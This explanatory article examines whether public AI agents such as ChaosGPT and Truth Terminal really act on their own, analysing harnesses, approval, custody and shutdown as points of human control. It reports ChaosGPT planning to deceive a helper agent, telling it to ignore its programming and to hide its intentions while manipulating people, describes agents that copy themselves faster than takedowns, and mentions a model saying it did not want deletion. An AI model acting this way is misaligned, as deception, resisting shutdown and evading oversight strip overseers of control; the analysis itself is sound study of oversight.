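# Disputed claims that public AI agents act on their own, from ChaosGPT and Truth Terminal to Moltbook

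## Where a human can steer an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it take actions, such as posting a message or sending a payment, one after another. Since 2023, several agents have posted, traded or argued in public under the claim that they were acting on their own. The people or teams who set up and ran these agents, called handlers, did very different amounts of the work. Some did little more than write a goal. Others chose which of the model's drafts to post, approved or rejected each post, or controlled the passwords and money. Disputes about agents like Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X, are largely about who did which of these things, and the public normally sees only the posts.

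Doubts about whether a machine acts on its own are older than computers. From 1770, audiences watched the Mechanical Turk, a supposed automaton, play chess while a human chess master hidden in its cabinet moved the pieces. The first full explanation did not appear until 1857, three years after a fire destroyed the machine.

### How an agent is built

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a web page, log in to anything or spend money. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, does those things. The harness sends the model its instructions, its goal and a list of tools, which are actions it can request, such as "search the web" or "publish this message". The model's reply may contain a request for one of them. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. This cycle repeats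 until the model reaches the goal or the harness hits some limit. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Willison (2025), who had once collected 211 competing definitions, settled on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides each turn of the loop into gathering context, taking action and observing the outcome.

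Suppose the agent runs a weather account. The harness fetches the forecast, and the model writes "Rain by four, take a coat" with a command to publish it. The harness logs in with a password that somebody gave it and posts the line. On the next turn, the model receives the number of likes. The model reads and posts only through the harness, so whoever controls the harness can add a sentence to what the model reads, throw away what it wrote, or publish something it never wrote.

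Agents act through accounts. A social media account can be accessed with a password or an API key, a long string of characters that lets a program use the account. Money can be held in an ordinary payment account or a cryptocurrency wallet, and *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes efforts to connect agents to both. A wallet depends on a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone who has the key can move the funds without a verified identity, as Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. The key is easy to copy, and outsiders can't tell from the wallet how many people have it.

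These disputes often involve memecoins, which are cryptocurrency tokens based on jokes, with prices that depend on attention. A memecoin's market capitalisation is its last price multiplied by the number of tokens. If a billion tokens exist and the last one sold for two cents, the market capitalisation is $20 million, and someone with a tenth of the tokens has $2 million on paper. But if all the buyers together are offering $100,000, that is the most the holder can get today. Attention to a seemingly independent agent can move a memecoin's price a long way, so people with tokens to sell have a reason to want an agent to look independent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) mentions a memecoin that rose 1,800% amid excitement over supposedly conscious agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

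### The seven control points

A control point is a place where a handler can steer an agent. The goal, training and prompt are control points that come into play before the model starts writing a post.

A person can steer an agent by setting its goal, for example by telling a travel assistant to find the cheapest flight to Lisbon by Friday. Willison deliberately left the words "set by a user" out of his definition because in some systems one model sets the goal for another, though a person usually sets the first goal.

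Training adjusts a model's internal numbers on example texts until it writes in a certain way without instructions. A shop might train a general model on ten years of its own customer letters so that it answers in the shop's tone. A handler who picks the texts strongly influences the agent's character, and readers can't tell from its later posts which texts were used.

The prompt is the text that the harness gives the model each time it runs, such as standing instructions, a persona and notes from earlier sessions. A restaurant's booking assistant may be told to "be polite and never discuss other restaurants". *When Agents Talk*, by the security company 10a Labs (2026), explains that handlers on Moltbook write files with names like SOUL.md and HEARTBEAT.md that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent whose file says it longs for freedom will post about freedom without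 further human input. 10a Labs still doesn't attribute everything these agents do to their handlers, because a running agent answers other agents around the clock, which can produce results that no single person directed.

Selection means that the handler picks one of several drafts the model has written, as people do when they ask a chatbot for five birthday messages and send the one they like. The model still writes every word, but selection can greatly change what the public sees. If one draft in a hundred is startling, a model that posts its first draft will startle readers 1% of the time. A handler who reads a hundred drafts before each post has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63%, of finding at least one startling draft, and with three hundred drafts the chance is about 95%. Followers would then see startling posts most of the time, even though the model rarely writes them.

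Approval means that the handler must say yes before a draft goes out or the agent acts. For example, an email assistant may write a reply and wait for its user to press "send". *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that handle money, counts a system as an autonomous financial agent only if it can pay without a human approving each transaction.

Approving an agent's actions may give a human little control over it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) worry about "rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides figures on the problem. Under its older default settings, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked the user before each action. Users approved 97% of these requests, although they were more selective about the agent's plans, rejecting 39% of them. An experiment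 with 1,053 paid testers replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace manual approval with an automated check, and hired testers in a practice environment had less to lose than the handler of a famous account. Still, the statement "a human approved every post" does not by itself show whether that person reviewed the posts carefully or just clicked through a queue.

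Custody means holding the passwords and private keys to an agent's accounts. A handler can have custody even if the model decides what to post or buy. Whoever has custody can post as the agent, delete its posts or empty its wallet while the model is not running.

Shutdown, the power to stop the agent, is the last form of control a person loses as agents become more autonomous. Feng and colleagues rank agents by the user's role, from an operator who does most of the planning to an observer who can only read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch.

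Nothing in this list depends on how capable the model is. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a decision by the developer, separate from capability. In their view, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised is more autonomous than a versatile agent that stops to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) likewise treats autonomy as a property of a particular deployment, shaped by the model, the user's habits of oversight and the product's design. One handler may approve every line a model writes, while another using the same model may not have checked it for a month. The model an account uses is therefore very weak evidence of who is steering it.

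### Four accounts of one post

A short message on an account labelled as an AI, such as "I do not want to be switched off", could have come about in at least four ways.

| What happened | What the handler did | Who could have stopped the post |
|---|---|---|
| A human wrote it and posed as an AI | Used custody of the account to publish their own words | The human who wrote it |
| The model wrote it and a human chose or approved it | Used selection or approval, usually on top of goal, training and prompt | The handler, by picking another draft or saying no |
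| The model wrote and posted it under a goal that a human had set | Acted only beforehand, through goal, prompt and perhaps training | The handler, by shutting the agent down or changing the password in time |
| The model wrote and posted it and no human could have stepped in | Acted, if at all, only before the launch | Nobody |

Real cases mix these forms of control. A handler who lets the agent post freely but deletes the dull posts an hour later is still selecting posts, and one account can switch from approval to free posting and back within a week. Headlines can also obscure the difference between an agent that nobody stopped and one that nobody could have stopped. In the first case, the handler still had the password but was asleep or content with what the agent was doing.

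### Why the post rarely tells them apart

All four histories can produce identical text. In three of them a model wrote the words, so even a flawless detector of machine text would at best identify the human impostor and could not tell the other three apart. People are not flawless detectors either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a test in which university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human-written ones, where guessing would give 50%. An impostor can also ask a chatbot for the text and paste it in.

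Technical labels of origin have a similar weakness. Some editing tools attach a signed record of how a file was made. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what cryptocurrency technology and AI can do for each other, describes how a person can easily get around such records by generating a text with an AI system and retyping it in one of these editors, which then gives it valid credentials for a human author.

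Li scored Moltbook accounts for themes that might suggest human involvement, such as advertising or heavy-handed talk about being a machine. The study also measured how regularly each account posted, treating irregular timing as a sign of human prompting. The theme scores and posting regularity had no significant association (P = 0.20, with an association of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1). This does not prove that text is useless as evidence, because keyword matching is a crude way to identify themes and posting times are only an indirect sign of prompting.

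Even the company that runs a model cannot always tell whether a human is involved in an agent's actions. Anthropic examined about a million actions that customers' agents had requested from its models, along with the surrounding instructions and conversation, and had a model judge whether a human was involved. It found human involvement in 73% of them. Manual checks showed that the judging model sometimes saw a human where there was none, which makes the figure too high. But Anthropic also warns that an agent that looks autonomous from its side may have a human reviewer further down the line whom it cannot see, which would make the figure too low. A reader with only the finished post has little to go on, and has to look for evidence about the control points themselves, such as logs, timing and who holds the keys.

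### Intelligence autonomy and execution autonomy

"Autonomous" also has two meanings that public claims tend to merge, and Allen and colleagues separate them. Intelligence autonomy, the usual sense in AI research, means that a system acts on its own perception, learning and experience rather than strictly following rules that a programmer wrote in advance. Execution autonomy comes from blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep jointly so that no single one can rewrite them. Programs that run on a blockchain, known as smart contracts, are autonomous in the sense that they resist tampering, censorship and shutdown, even if they have no intelligence. Today's AI agents tend to have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but run on a server that an administrator can switch off.

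The survey applies this distinction to a common sales claim, that an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet can earn, spend and "survive" by itself and so is autonomous. Allen and colleagues answer that a wallet provides neither kind of autonomy, because it does not make the model more intelligent or harder to manipulate or shut down. A wallet adds automation by letting the agent make payments without a human approving each one, but conventional payment systems can offer that too. Allen and colleagues do grant blockchains one advantage, that the payment network will not treat an agent's transactions differently from a person's.

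A startling post is at most evidence about intelligence autonomy. Its wording has almost no bearing on whether a human could have stepped in, which is a question of execution autonomy.

A strong version of that claim would require what Qu and colleagues call a "self-sovereign agent", which works without real-time oversight, earns enough to cover its costs, can move or copy itself between computers, and adapts when conditions change. They describe four levels of progress toward such an agent. At Level 1, a sponsor supplies the accounts and computing power, and the agent can be stopped simply by ending the process or revoking its credentials. At Level 2, the agent's expected revenue at least equals its operating cost, which includes running the model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Its host can still shut it down, however much money it has. At Level 3, it starts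 new copies faster than others can take them down, and at Level 4 it also revises its own methods. Qu and colleagues expect systems like this in the near term and argue that the parts already exist, but they concede that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions.

Qu and colleagues treat a wallet as a necessary part of the design, which fits with the survey's view that a wallet is far from sufficient. It also matters whose wallet it is. In one arrangement they consider, the agent and its copies share a wallet with the developer, who can stop them by withdrawing the money.

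An agent doesn't need to be fully self-sovereign, or earn any money, to make a single post that nobody could have prevented. But nobody can have kept a copy of the password or key, which is hard to prove because copying one takes a second. Remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware signs a certificate stating which program is running, is meant to help prove it. Even if the handler has no copy, the company that hosts the server can turn it off, and the social network can suspend the account.

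## ChaosGPT: a goal set by a human and a log the human published

ChaosGPT was an AI agent that an anonymous person set up in April 2023 with instructions to destroy humanity. It posted on Twitter (now X), and its handler uploaded YouTube videos that showed its output step by step. The handler never hid that a person had chosen the goal. The claim of autonomy was only that nobody approved the program's actions once it had started. The evidence for this came almost entirely from the handler.

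### How Auto-GPT looped

ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, a free program that Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released on 30 March 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. An early description, which a forum post titled *Auto-GPT open-sourced disaster* reproduces, presented the program as a way to develop businesses and increase net worth. Users ran it on their own computers and paid OpenAI for access to the model. They typed in a name for the agent, a description of its role and up to five goals, and the program then ran in a loop. The code of a slightly later version of Auto-GPT shows the steps:

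1. The program sends the model a prompt that contains the name, role and goals, along with notes from memory and the recent history. The prompt ends by telling the model to determine the next command.
2. The model replies in a fixed format, with its "thoughts" in one part and a single command in the other.
3. The program prints the thoughts on the screen.
4. In the default mode, the program shows the command and waits for the user's permission.
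5. The program carries out the command, stores the result and returns to the first step.

A developer reconstructed the prompt and published it on OpenAI's forum as *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*. The prompt lists twenty commands, including searching Google, reading a web page, starting a helper agent, writing a file, running code and sending a tweet. The "thoughts" part has separate fields for reasoning, a plan and self-criticism. The prompt also includes an instruction that the model's decisions must be made "independently without seeking user assistance", so an Auto-GPT agent that never asked its user for advice was following an instruction.

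By default, the user had to approve every step. The early instructions for Auto-GPT told users to type "NEXT COMMAND" after each action to let the program continue. In the later version, the user could type "y" to allow the command, "n" to quit, or a comment, which the program passed to the model instead of running the command. The user could also approve a series of commands at once. For example, typing "y -10" allowed ten in a row, nine of which the model had not yet written.

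Continuous mode skips step 4. The user turns it on by adding one word to the launch command, and the program then carries out whatever command the model writes without asking for approval. The early instructions described this mode as "100% automated" and "potentially dangerous", and warned that the AI might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorise". The current user guide for AutoGPT, as the project now spells its name, still includes this warning. It also explains that pressing Ctrl+C stops the program and that users can limit the number of cycles in advance. The early instructions presented Auto-GPT as an example of GPT-4 "running fully autonomously", while the project's later documentation calls the original program "semi-autonomous".

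### The videos and the tweets

The handler uploaded the first video, "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity", on 5 April 2023. According to Know Your Meme's *ChaosGPT*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, the video's description linked to the Twitter account and identified the agent as a modified Auto-GPT using OpenAI's official service.

Inquirer's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To "Destroy Humanity"* (2023) recounts that the video opened with a message that continuous mode was enabled, followed by the program's warning against using it. The handler had therefore already chosen the mode at launch, but could still stop before the agent did anything. The program then displayed the agent's description, "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", and its five goals, which were to wipe out humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos and destruction,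 control people by manipulating them, and become immortal. Each goal had a short explanation. The one for the third goal was that the AI "finds pleasure in creating chaos and destruction". The loop began after the handler confirmed.

In its first reply, the model proposed finding the most destructive weapons available so that it could plan how to use them. Futurism, a technology news site, quoted the three steps of the model's plan: search Google for "most destructive weapons", write an article on the results, and work the weapons into its long-term strategy. The search turned up a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. The model then output a plan to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons.

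Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) describes how the model started a helper agent, which ran on OpenAI's older model GPT-3.5, to do more research on weapons. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. The main model wrote a plan to deceive the helper and told it to ignore its programming. When this failed, the main model went back to searching Google by itself.

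The account posted its first two tweets that morning, fifteen minutes apart. In one, it asked what would happen "if I got my hands on" a Tsar Bomba. In the other, it called human beings "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and promised to eliminate them. Vice found that the account had 19 followers at the time.

A second video, "ChaosGPT: Hidden Message", appeared within about a week. In it, the model wrote that it lacked the power and resources to destroy humanity and would start with manipulation, a more achievable goal. According to Vice's *AI Tasked With ‘Destroying Humanity’ Now ‘Working on Control Over Humanity’*, the new plan was to analyse the comments on earlier tweets, answer them and research manipulation techniques. The model wrote that it would use Twitter "while attempting to conceal my true intentions". The account then tweeted that "the masses are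 easily swayed", with the hashtags #Domination and #Control. On 9 April it answered several users by name and told one of them that humanity was doomed. It had about 2,600 followers when Vice wrote about the second video. Twitter suspended the account on 20 April.

### What the handler controlled

The handler set the goals, and the setup text also gave the agent its motives. A viewer who started the video a minute late could easily have thought the model had come to hate humanity by itself. The model did decide which goal on the handler's list to pursue first.

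Auto-GPT's prompt accounts for much of what looked like strategy in ChaosGPT's behavior. The developer who published the prompt tried it with the goal of writing a short story about flowers. The model googled the meanings of flowers, started a helper agent to come up with ideas, and planned to tweet the finished story to the user. ChaosGPT also searched Google, started a helper and tweeted. The developer thought the helpers were unnecessary because the main model could have made the same decisions.

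The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the agent planned to manipulate people only within the law. This odd limit probably also came from the prompt, since Auto-GPT's standard prompt tells the model to choose "simple strategies with no legal complications". But the handler had modified the program, and none of the coverage explains how, so ChaosGPT's prompt may have differed from the standard one.

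*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of ways AI could cause disasters, says the project "bypassed the AI's safety filters". The news reports mention no technical method of doing this, only that the user typed a villain's role into a form and the main model accepted it. The helper's answer about peace suggests that OpenAI's safety training still had some effect.

Vice reports that the agent was still in continuous mode in the second video, so approval was off in both. But the videos don't cover everything the account posted in its two weeks on Twitter. The handler could have switched back to the default mode between recordings, or typed some of the tweets.

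Continuous mode also prevents the handler from choosing among drafts, because the program acts on the model's first reply. The handler could still choose among whole runs, for example by starting the program ten times and uploading only the funniest recording.

The handler almost certainly controlled the Twitter account. Auto-GPT's standard command list includes sending a tweet but not opening an account, and the instructions have users enter the keys for OpenAI and Google by hand. Presumably the handler opened the account and gave the program access in a similar way. Futurism noticed that the account followed only OpenAI's. The standard list has no command for following anyone, so the handler probably did this too. The tweets of 9 April, however, seem to have come from the program. Each answered two different people in a single message, as one would expect from a program that can send tweets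 but has no command for replying to them.

The handler could shut the agent down at any time by pressing Ctrl+C or turning off the computer. OpenAI could also have cut off access to the model, and Twitter did cut off the account. In continuous mode, a program with the goal of destroying humanity has no natural stopping point, yet the first video ended after about 24 minutes, and viewers could not tell whether the program kept running afterward. The handler chose when to film and what to upload.

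### A log that only the handler could check

The videos showed the five goals, the web searches and the helper agent, which an outsider could not have learned about from the account's threatening tweets. But the videos were supposed to document the conduct of the handler, who also made them, so they are weaker evidence than a record kept by someone else. The handler also had something to gain from an entertaining story, and the first video drew more than 119,000 views in a week.

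The handler stayed anonymous, and the coverage doesn't mention a release of the modified code or any unsuccessful runs. Auto-GPT also saves activity and error logs in a folder, but the reports refer only to the videos. Publishing those logs would have made the handler's account slightly easier to check, although the handler could have edited them first.

The flower experiment shows how a person could produce a misleading log. The developer ran Auto-GPT's prompt through GPT-4 by hand, doing the program's part of the loop himself. When he disliked how the model instructed a helper agent, he changed the prompt and ran that step again. Someone could do the same with ChaosGPT's goals, keep the best reply at each step, and have a modified program display a transcript that looks just like one from an uninterrupted run in continuous mode.

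Still, there are reasons to think the first video was real. Anyone could download Auto-GPT and enter the same goals, and the agent's behaviour matches what the program produced for other users. Twitter's timestamps put the first two tweets fifteen minutes apart, which fits within the 24-minute recording, although a person typing the tweets during the recording would have left the same timestamps. The agent's failures also count slightly in the video's favour, because someone staging a frightening hoax would have little reason to include a helper that wanted peace, but the failures were funny and probably drew viewers too. The simplest explanation is that the first video shows an ordinary Auto-GPT run. The case for the later tweets is weaker, because much less is known about how the account produced them.

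People raised these doubts at the time in a thread titled *ChaosGPT* on OpenAI's forum. One participant asked, "Who's to say ChaosGPT is even running?" and explained that the agent was just a copy of Auto-GPT that anyone could run on a laptop, and that it would stop when the laptop was off. Others called it clickbait or a joke. One commenter wanted it shut down immediately and suspected that its silly fixation on the Tsar Bomba was meant to make people think it was harmless. On that view, even a failure is a sign of danger, so nothing in the log could have reassured the commenter.

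Outlook Business' *After ChatGPT, What Is ChaosGPT, The AI Threatening To Destroy Humanity?* notes that little was known about the account's handler. It also quotes an unhelpful reply in which the account, answering a question on Twitter, urged the other user to keep something called "CounterChaosGPT" running and to share any useful details.

Sources disagree about which model ChaosGPT used. The Decoder reported that it ran on GPT-3.5, a participant in the forum thread thought it was mostly GPT-4, and Outlook Business linked it to GPT-4 through Auto-GPT. Auto-GPT's design may explain the disagreement. It normally used GPT-4 for its main replies and GPT-3.5 for helpers and summaries, but it also had a setting that used only GPT-3.5. Which model ChaosGPT used matters mainly for judging what the run can show about either model's abilities.

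### The headlines and the log

Futurism described the run as an AI trying its best to destroy humanity, and joked that it returned to Google "with its tail between its legs". IFLScience's *An AI Program Is Currently Trying To Destroy Humanity* said the attempt was happening "right now, as you read this", which the author could not have known from a recorded video. It also called Auto-GPT a language model, but Auto-GPT was a program that used one.

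The reported log of the first video is much less dramatic, with only a few Google searches, an unsuccessful attempt to get help and two tweets. The words "tried its best" suggest determination, but the log cannot show that, because the model was writing the next step toward a goal it had been given, in a format that required a plan each time. Inquirer argued that the program had no motivations and was following its user's commands, and Futurism itself thought the worrying part was mostly the human motives behind the experiment.

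*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* called ChaosGPT "merely a warning" because it could not make successful long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. Those were the limits of a model and a program from the spring of 2023, so ChaosGPT's failure is not evidence of what agents can do in 2026.

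## Truth Terminal's posts: who wrote, chose and approved them

Truth Terminal began posting on X in June 2024 as @truth_terminal. ChaosGPT's handler had stayed anonymous, but the person behind this account soon became known as Andy Ayrey, a designer from New Zealand, who gave interviews and answered sceptics in public. He has said that the model writes all of its own posts. He has also described choosing among its drafts, and according to two news reports, he approved posts before they went out. Writing, choosing and approving are separate steps, so more of these claims can be true together than people arguing on X suggested.

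### The religion that two copies of Claude invented

In early 2024 Ayrey spent his evenings talking to Claude 3 Opus, a model that Anthropic had just released. According to Pirate Wires, a technology news site, he would raise subjects such as consciousness or disappearing into the void and then gently push the model further. To free up his evenings, he set up two copies of Claude to talk to each other without him. One had a prompt full of ideas about self-awareness, and the other was prompted to imitate a computer. On 19 March 2024 he launched a website, Infinite Backrooms, to display the conversations.

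*Truth Terminal*, a chronology on the forum LessWrong, describes the opening script. It told the models that they were in a safe place, gave them Ctrl+C as a "safeword", and promised that Ayrey would step in if things became dangerous, which he never did. The chronology originally stated that Ayrey had fine-tuned Claude, or trained it further on chosen texts. According to a correction at the end, he only gave it long, strange prompts, some written with the help of other copies of Claude.

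Prompts alone can take Claude a long way in this direction. On 20 March, the day after the website opened, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London gave Claude 3 Opus a prompt that made it play the command line of an imaginary computer with godlike powers. Within a few exchanges, Claude announced the arrival of a future Buddha. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) traces the imagery in such conversations to sacred texts, science fiction and small online communities, and suggests thinking of the model as playing a character.

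Shanahan held this conversation through Anthropic's interface for developers, which lets the user edit Claude's replies before continuing. Twice he finished a reply that had broken off, adding seven words in all, and once he inserted an imaginary file. Ayrey's early talks with Claude also went through Anthropic's developer tools. Nothing suggests that he edited the replies, but a reader couldn't tell from a transcript, and we know about Shanahan's edits only because he disclosed them.

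Ayrey told Pirate Wires that in about a third of some 9,000 conversations the two Claudes drifted towards ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In one, they made up a religion around "goatse", a shock image, notorious on the early web, of a man stretching his anus. Ayrey thought it made sense as a joke religion and called it "quite a sticky meme".

Ayrey then did much to popularise the goatse religion. According to Blockworks' October 2024 timeline, *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, he published a paper called *When AIs Play God(se)* on 20 April 2024, with Claude as co-author and a "Department of Divine Shitposting" as the affiliation. The copy of Claude that helped him draft it had not taken part in the Backrooms conversations. According to Ettinger, in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become*, Ayrey argued in the paper that religious ideas from language models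 might "break human cognitive and cultural constraints". A human had therefore picked the goatse religion out of many machine conversations, written it up and published it before Truth Terminal existed.

### A copy of Ayrey, trained on the wrong moments

Ayrey's next idea was an AI copy of himself that could keep talking to Claude. He started from one of the Llama models, which Meta lets anyone download. Siwei Guai Guai (2024), in *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000*, identifies it as the "base" version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A base model has not yet been trained to be a polite assistant. It continues whatever text it is given, in the same style.

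The chronology on LessWrong lists Llama 3.1 instead. Meta released it on 23 July 2024, five weeks after the account's first post on 17 June, so the account must have started on the older model, though Ayrey may have switched later. Pirate Wires dates both the training and the new account to July, which is also too late given the date of the first post.

Sources also differ on the training texts. Siwei Guai Guai mentions Ayrey's personal conversations, while the chronology lists about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations plus the goatse paper. Ayrey told Agnew the total was "maybe 500 megabytes" in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview for the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Five hundred conversations would reach that size only if they averaged a megabyte each, about the length of two novels. Either there was a lot of other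 material or somebody mixed up the two numbers.

Ayrey had wanted the copy to have his curiosity and self-reflection, but it came out like his teenage self, who trolled people in World of Warcraft. He told Pirate Wires that a mistake in his code had oversampled the moments when something he wrote made Claude refuse. Oversampling can easily let a few examples dominate a model's training. Suppose that Claude refused in 2 exchanges out of every 100 and the code included each of those a hundred times. The refusals would then make up 200 of the 298 training examples, about two thirds.

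Siwei Guai Guai gives an earlier, more tentative version from July 2024, when Ayrey thought the oddness might come from oversampling certain subjects, including mental concepts, internet subcultures and the comic-book journalist Spider Jerusalem. Both versions attribute the oddness to oversampling, though of different things, and both depend on Ayrey's own account. Under either version, he had steered the agent heavily through its training, mostly unintentionally.

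Ayrey told Agnew that the first time he switched the model on, it wrote the way he speaks. He said it also wrote that it didn't want him to delete it and felt sad when he turned it off after playing with it. He found this disturbing. Shanahan and Singler point out that a model like this does nothing between replies, so it could not have been sad while it was off. The complaint does show that Ayrey ran the model in sessions, at least early on, and decided when each one ended.

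Comparing the account's posts with Ayrey's writing also would not show whether he was the real author. The model was trained on his messages and had learned to write like him, so the posts would closely match his writing whether he typed them or not.

### From the feed to a post

Truth Terminal first talked with other chatbots on a Discord server, an online chat room. It connected to X through an imitation computer terminal, a text screen where the model could type commands. Typing "twitter post" followed by a message in quotation marks published the message, and the command could also include the web address of a picture. The help text on the screen included a warning that the model sometimes got stuck on one thread of thought, an instruction to return to Twitter "ALWAYS", and a description of the posting command as the model's best friend. The account's constant posting therefore came partly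 from its prompt.

The chronology reproduces one command in full. Its message describes a dream of being a machine learning model stuck in a loop, and ends with the narrator relieved to wake up and "very grateful to be human". If the log is genuine, a model wrote this message. Posts in which the account complained of being trapped in a box are no better evidence of what the account was.

During a session the model also read posts on X. All of this text influenced what it wrote next but didn't determine it. As Shanahan and Singler explain, a model gives a probability to every possible next word, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. After "Once upon a time" the next word will probably be "there", but sometimes it won't be. Two runs from the same point can therefore produce quite different posts, which Ayrey calls branches.

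Ayrey told Agnew that he selects branches, finds "the salient parts", creates "completions" and works his way down "into branches of novelty". A completion is a continuation that the model writes, so this needn't mean that Ayrey finished the sentences himself. His account suggests that he could choose between continuations partway through a post, as well as between finished posts. For instance, he might get five openings from the model, pick the one about a dream, and have the model write five continuations of it.

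In July 2024 Siwei Guai Guai wrote that the model generated every post and that Ayrey then reviewed them and released some. It is less clear whether Ayrey continued to do this.

Strangers could also steer the model through the posts it read. In October 2024, traders who wanted publicity for their tokens flooded the account with messages. Squiffs, in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, quotes Ayrey complaining that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", meaning that every continuation he could choose from promoted tokens. Ayrey planned to change how the model saw messages addressed to it, and Pirate Wires reports that he eventually built a filter to reduce its dealings with cryptocurrency. Before the filter, the account once posted about a token because somebody threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave.

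### The typo of 20 October 2024

On 20 October 2024 the account posted that "grouops of meditating monks" had seen images of goatse in "DMT land", a reference to the hallucinogenic drug. According to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, dozens of users took the misspelling as a sign that a human was typing. One wrote, "I've never seen an AI make a typo." Holders of GOAT, a memecoin someone had launched ten days earlier based on the account's posts, began to sell.

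GOAT fell by nearly 60%, to a low of $0.21 on 21 October, and The Defiant put the loss of market capitalisation at more than $150 million. *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven ‘Terminal of Truths’* (Hoang, 2024) reports a 50% fall, from $0.40 to $0.20. The two percentages start from different prices, but both make $150 million look low. GOAT later traded at $0.39 with a market capitalisation of $413 million, which implies a little over a billion tokens. With that many tokens, the fall from $0.40 to $0.20 would have removed about $210 million, and the fall of nearly 60% to $0.21 about $300 million.

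Ayrey answered that language models are "simulators", which predict what comes next in a long string of text. He said Truth Terminal's spelling got worse the longer it read Twitter in a session, because it was imitating what it had read. He added that it "writes all of its own tweets" and that he did not "inject messaging into its prompting". The price recovered to $0.33 according to Hoang and to $0.39 according to The Defiant.

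The explanation is plausible, because a base model that continues text in the style of what came before will pick up misspellings along with the slang. If it is right, errors should become more frequent towards the end of a long session, but followers couldn't check this because they couldn't see where one session stopped and the next began. Ayrey also had a financial interest in their believing him. He disclosed at the same time that he held 1.25 million GOAT, and the recovery from $0.21 to $0.39 added about $225,000 to their value on paper, though he said he had never traded any.

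Both outlets blame the typo for the crash, and the timing fits. But memecoins often swing this much for other reasons. Ayrey's explanation also came out together with the news about his holdings, so it's hard to know which of them calmed the market.

The traders worried that a person was typing the posts, but a typo is weak evidence of that. They overlooked the better-documented possibility that a person was approving them. If the process Siwei Guai Guai described for July was still in place in October, Ayrey had read the misspelled post and let it through.

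### Do the statements contradict one another?

| Date | Statement | Control points concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July 2024 | Siwei Guai Guai: the model writes every post; Ayrey reviews them and releases some | Selection, approval |
| October 2024 | Squiffs: AI entirely controls the account, though it still has human "operators" | Unclear |
| October 2024 | Ettinger: Ayrey says he has the log-ins but does not post, has deleted two posts, and watches the model in real time | Custody, training |
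| 20–21 October 2024 | The Defiant: Ayrey says the model writes all its own posts and he injects no messaging | Prompt |
| October 2024 | Blockworks: AI writes the posts, and Ayrey approves them | Approval |
| After October 2024 | Agnew: Ayrey says he selects branches | Selection |
| March 2025 | Pirate Wires: Ayrey has built a crypto filter, and there are things he doesn't let the model tweet | Prompt, approval |

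"Writes all of its own tweets" and "I select branches" are compatible, since the model still does the writing. When traders accused Ayrey of typing the posts, he denied it, and nothing in the table shows otherwise. But his answer didn't mention the selection, so a trader who read only the denial could easily have concluded that the model also decided what to publish.

Ayrey's claim about prompting is harder to defend. He probably meant that he didn't secretly tell the model what to post. If he meant that nothing he wrote reached the model, the claim can't be right. The terminal's help text urged the model to post, and on 11 October Ayrey publicly asked the account whether it endorsed GOAT and got a yes twelve minutes later. The filter seems to have been added after his denial, so it doesn't contradict what he said, but choosing what the model won't read is also a way of steering it through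 the prompt.

The accounts differ most on approval. Ayrey had to delete two posts, which is hard to explain if he read each one before it went out. Ettinger reports that both contained the goatse image. The posting command carried pictures as web addresses, so he may have approved the text without seeing the pictures. Or he may have stopped approving posts one by one and only watched, which is what "monitoring" would normally mean. The post about the microwave threat also fits better with loose supervision, unless Ayrey found it funny and let it through.

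Neither Siwei Guai Guai nor Blockworks gives a source for the claim that Ayrey approved the posts, so both may rely on a single remark by him. The Blockworks timeline also describes the account as set up "to freely post its thoughts" a few paragraphs before it mentions his approval. The LessWrong chronology describes the model as posting "autonomously" from the first day. The arrangement could also have changed between July and October.

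Ayrey's remark to Pirate Wires about "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet" is the clearest evidence that he vetoed posts. He made it while explaining why he hoped to have a childhood trauma specialist talk to the model, and did not say how much he had withheld or since when.

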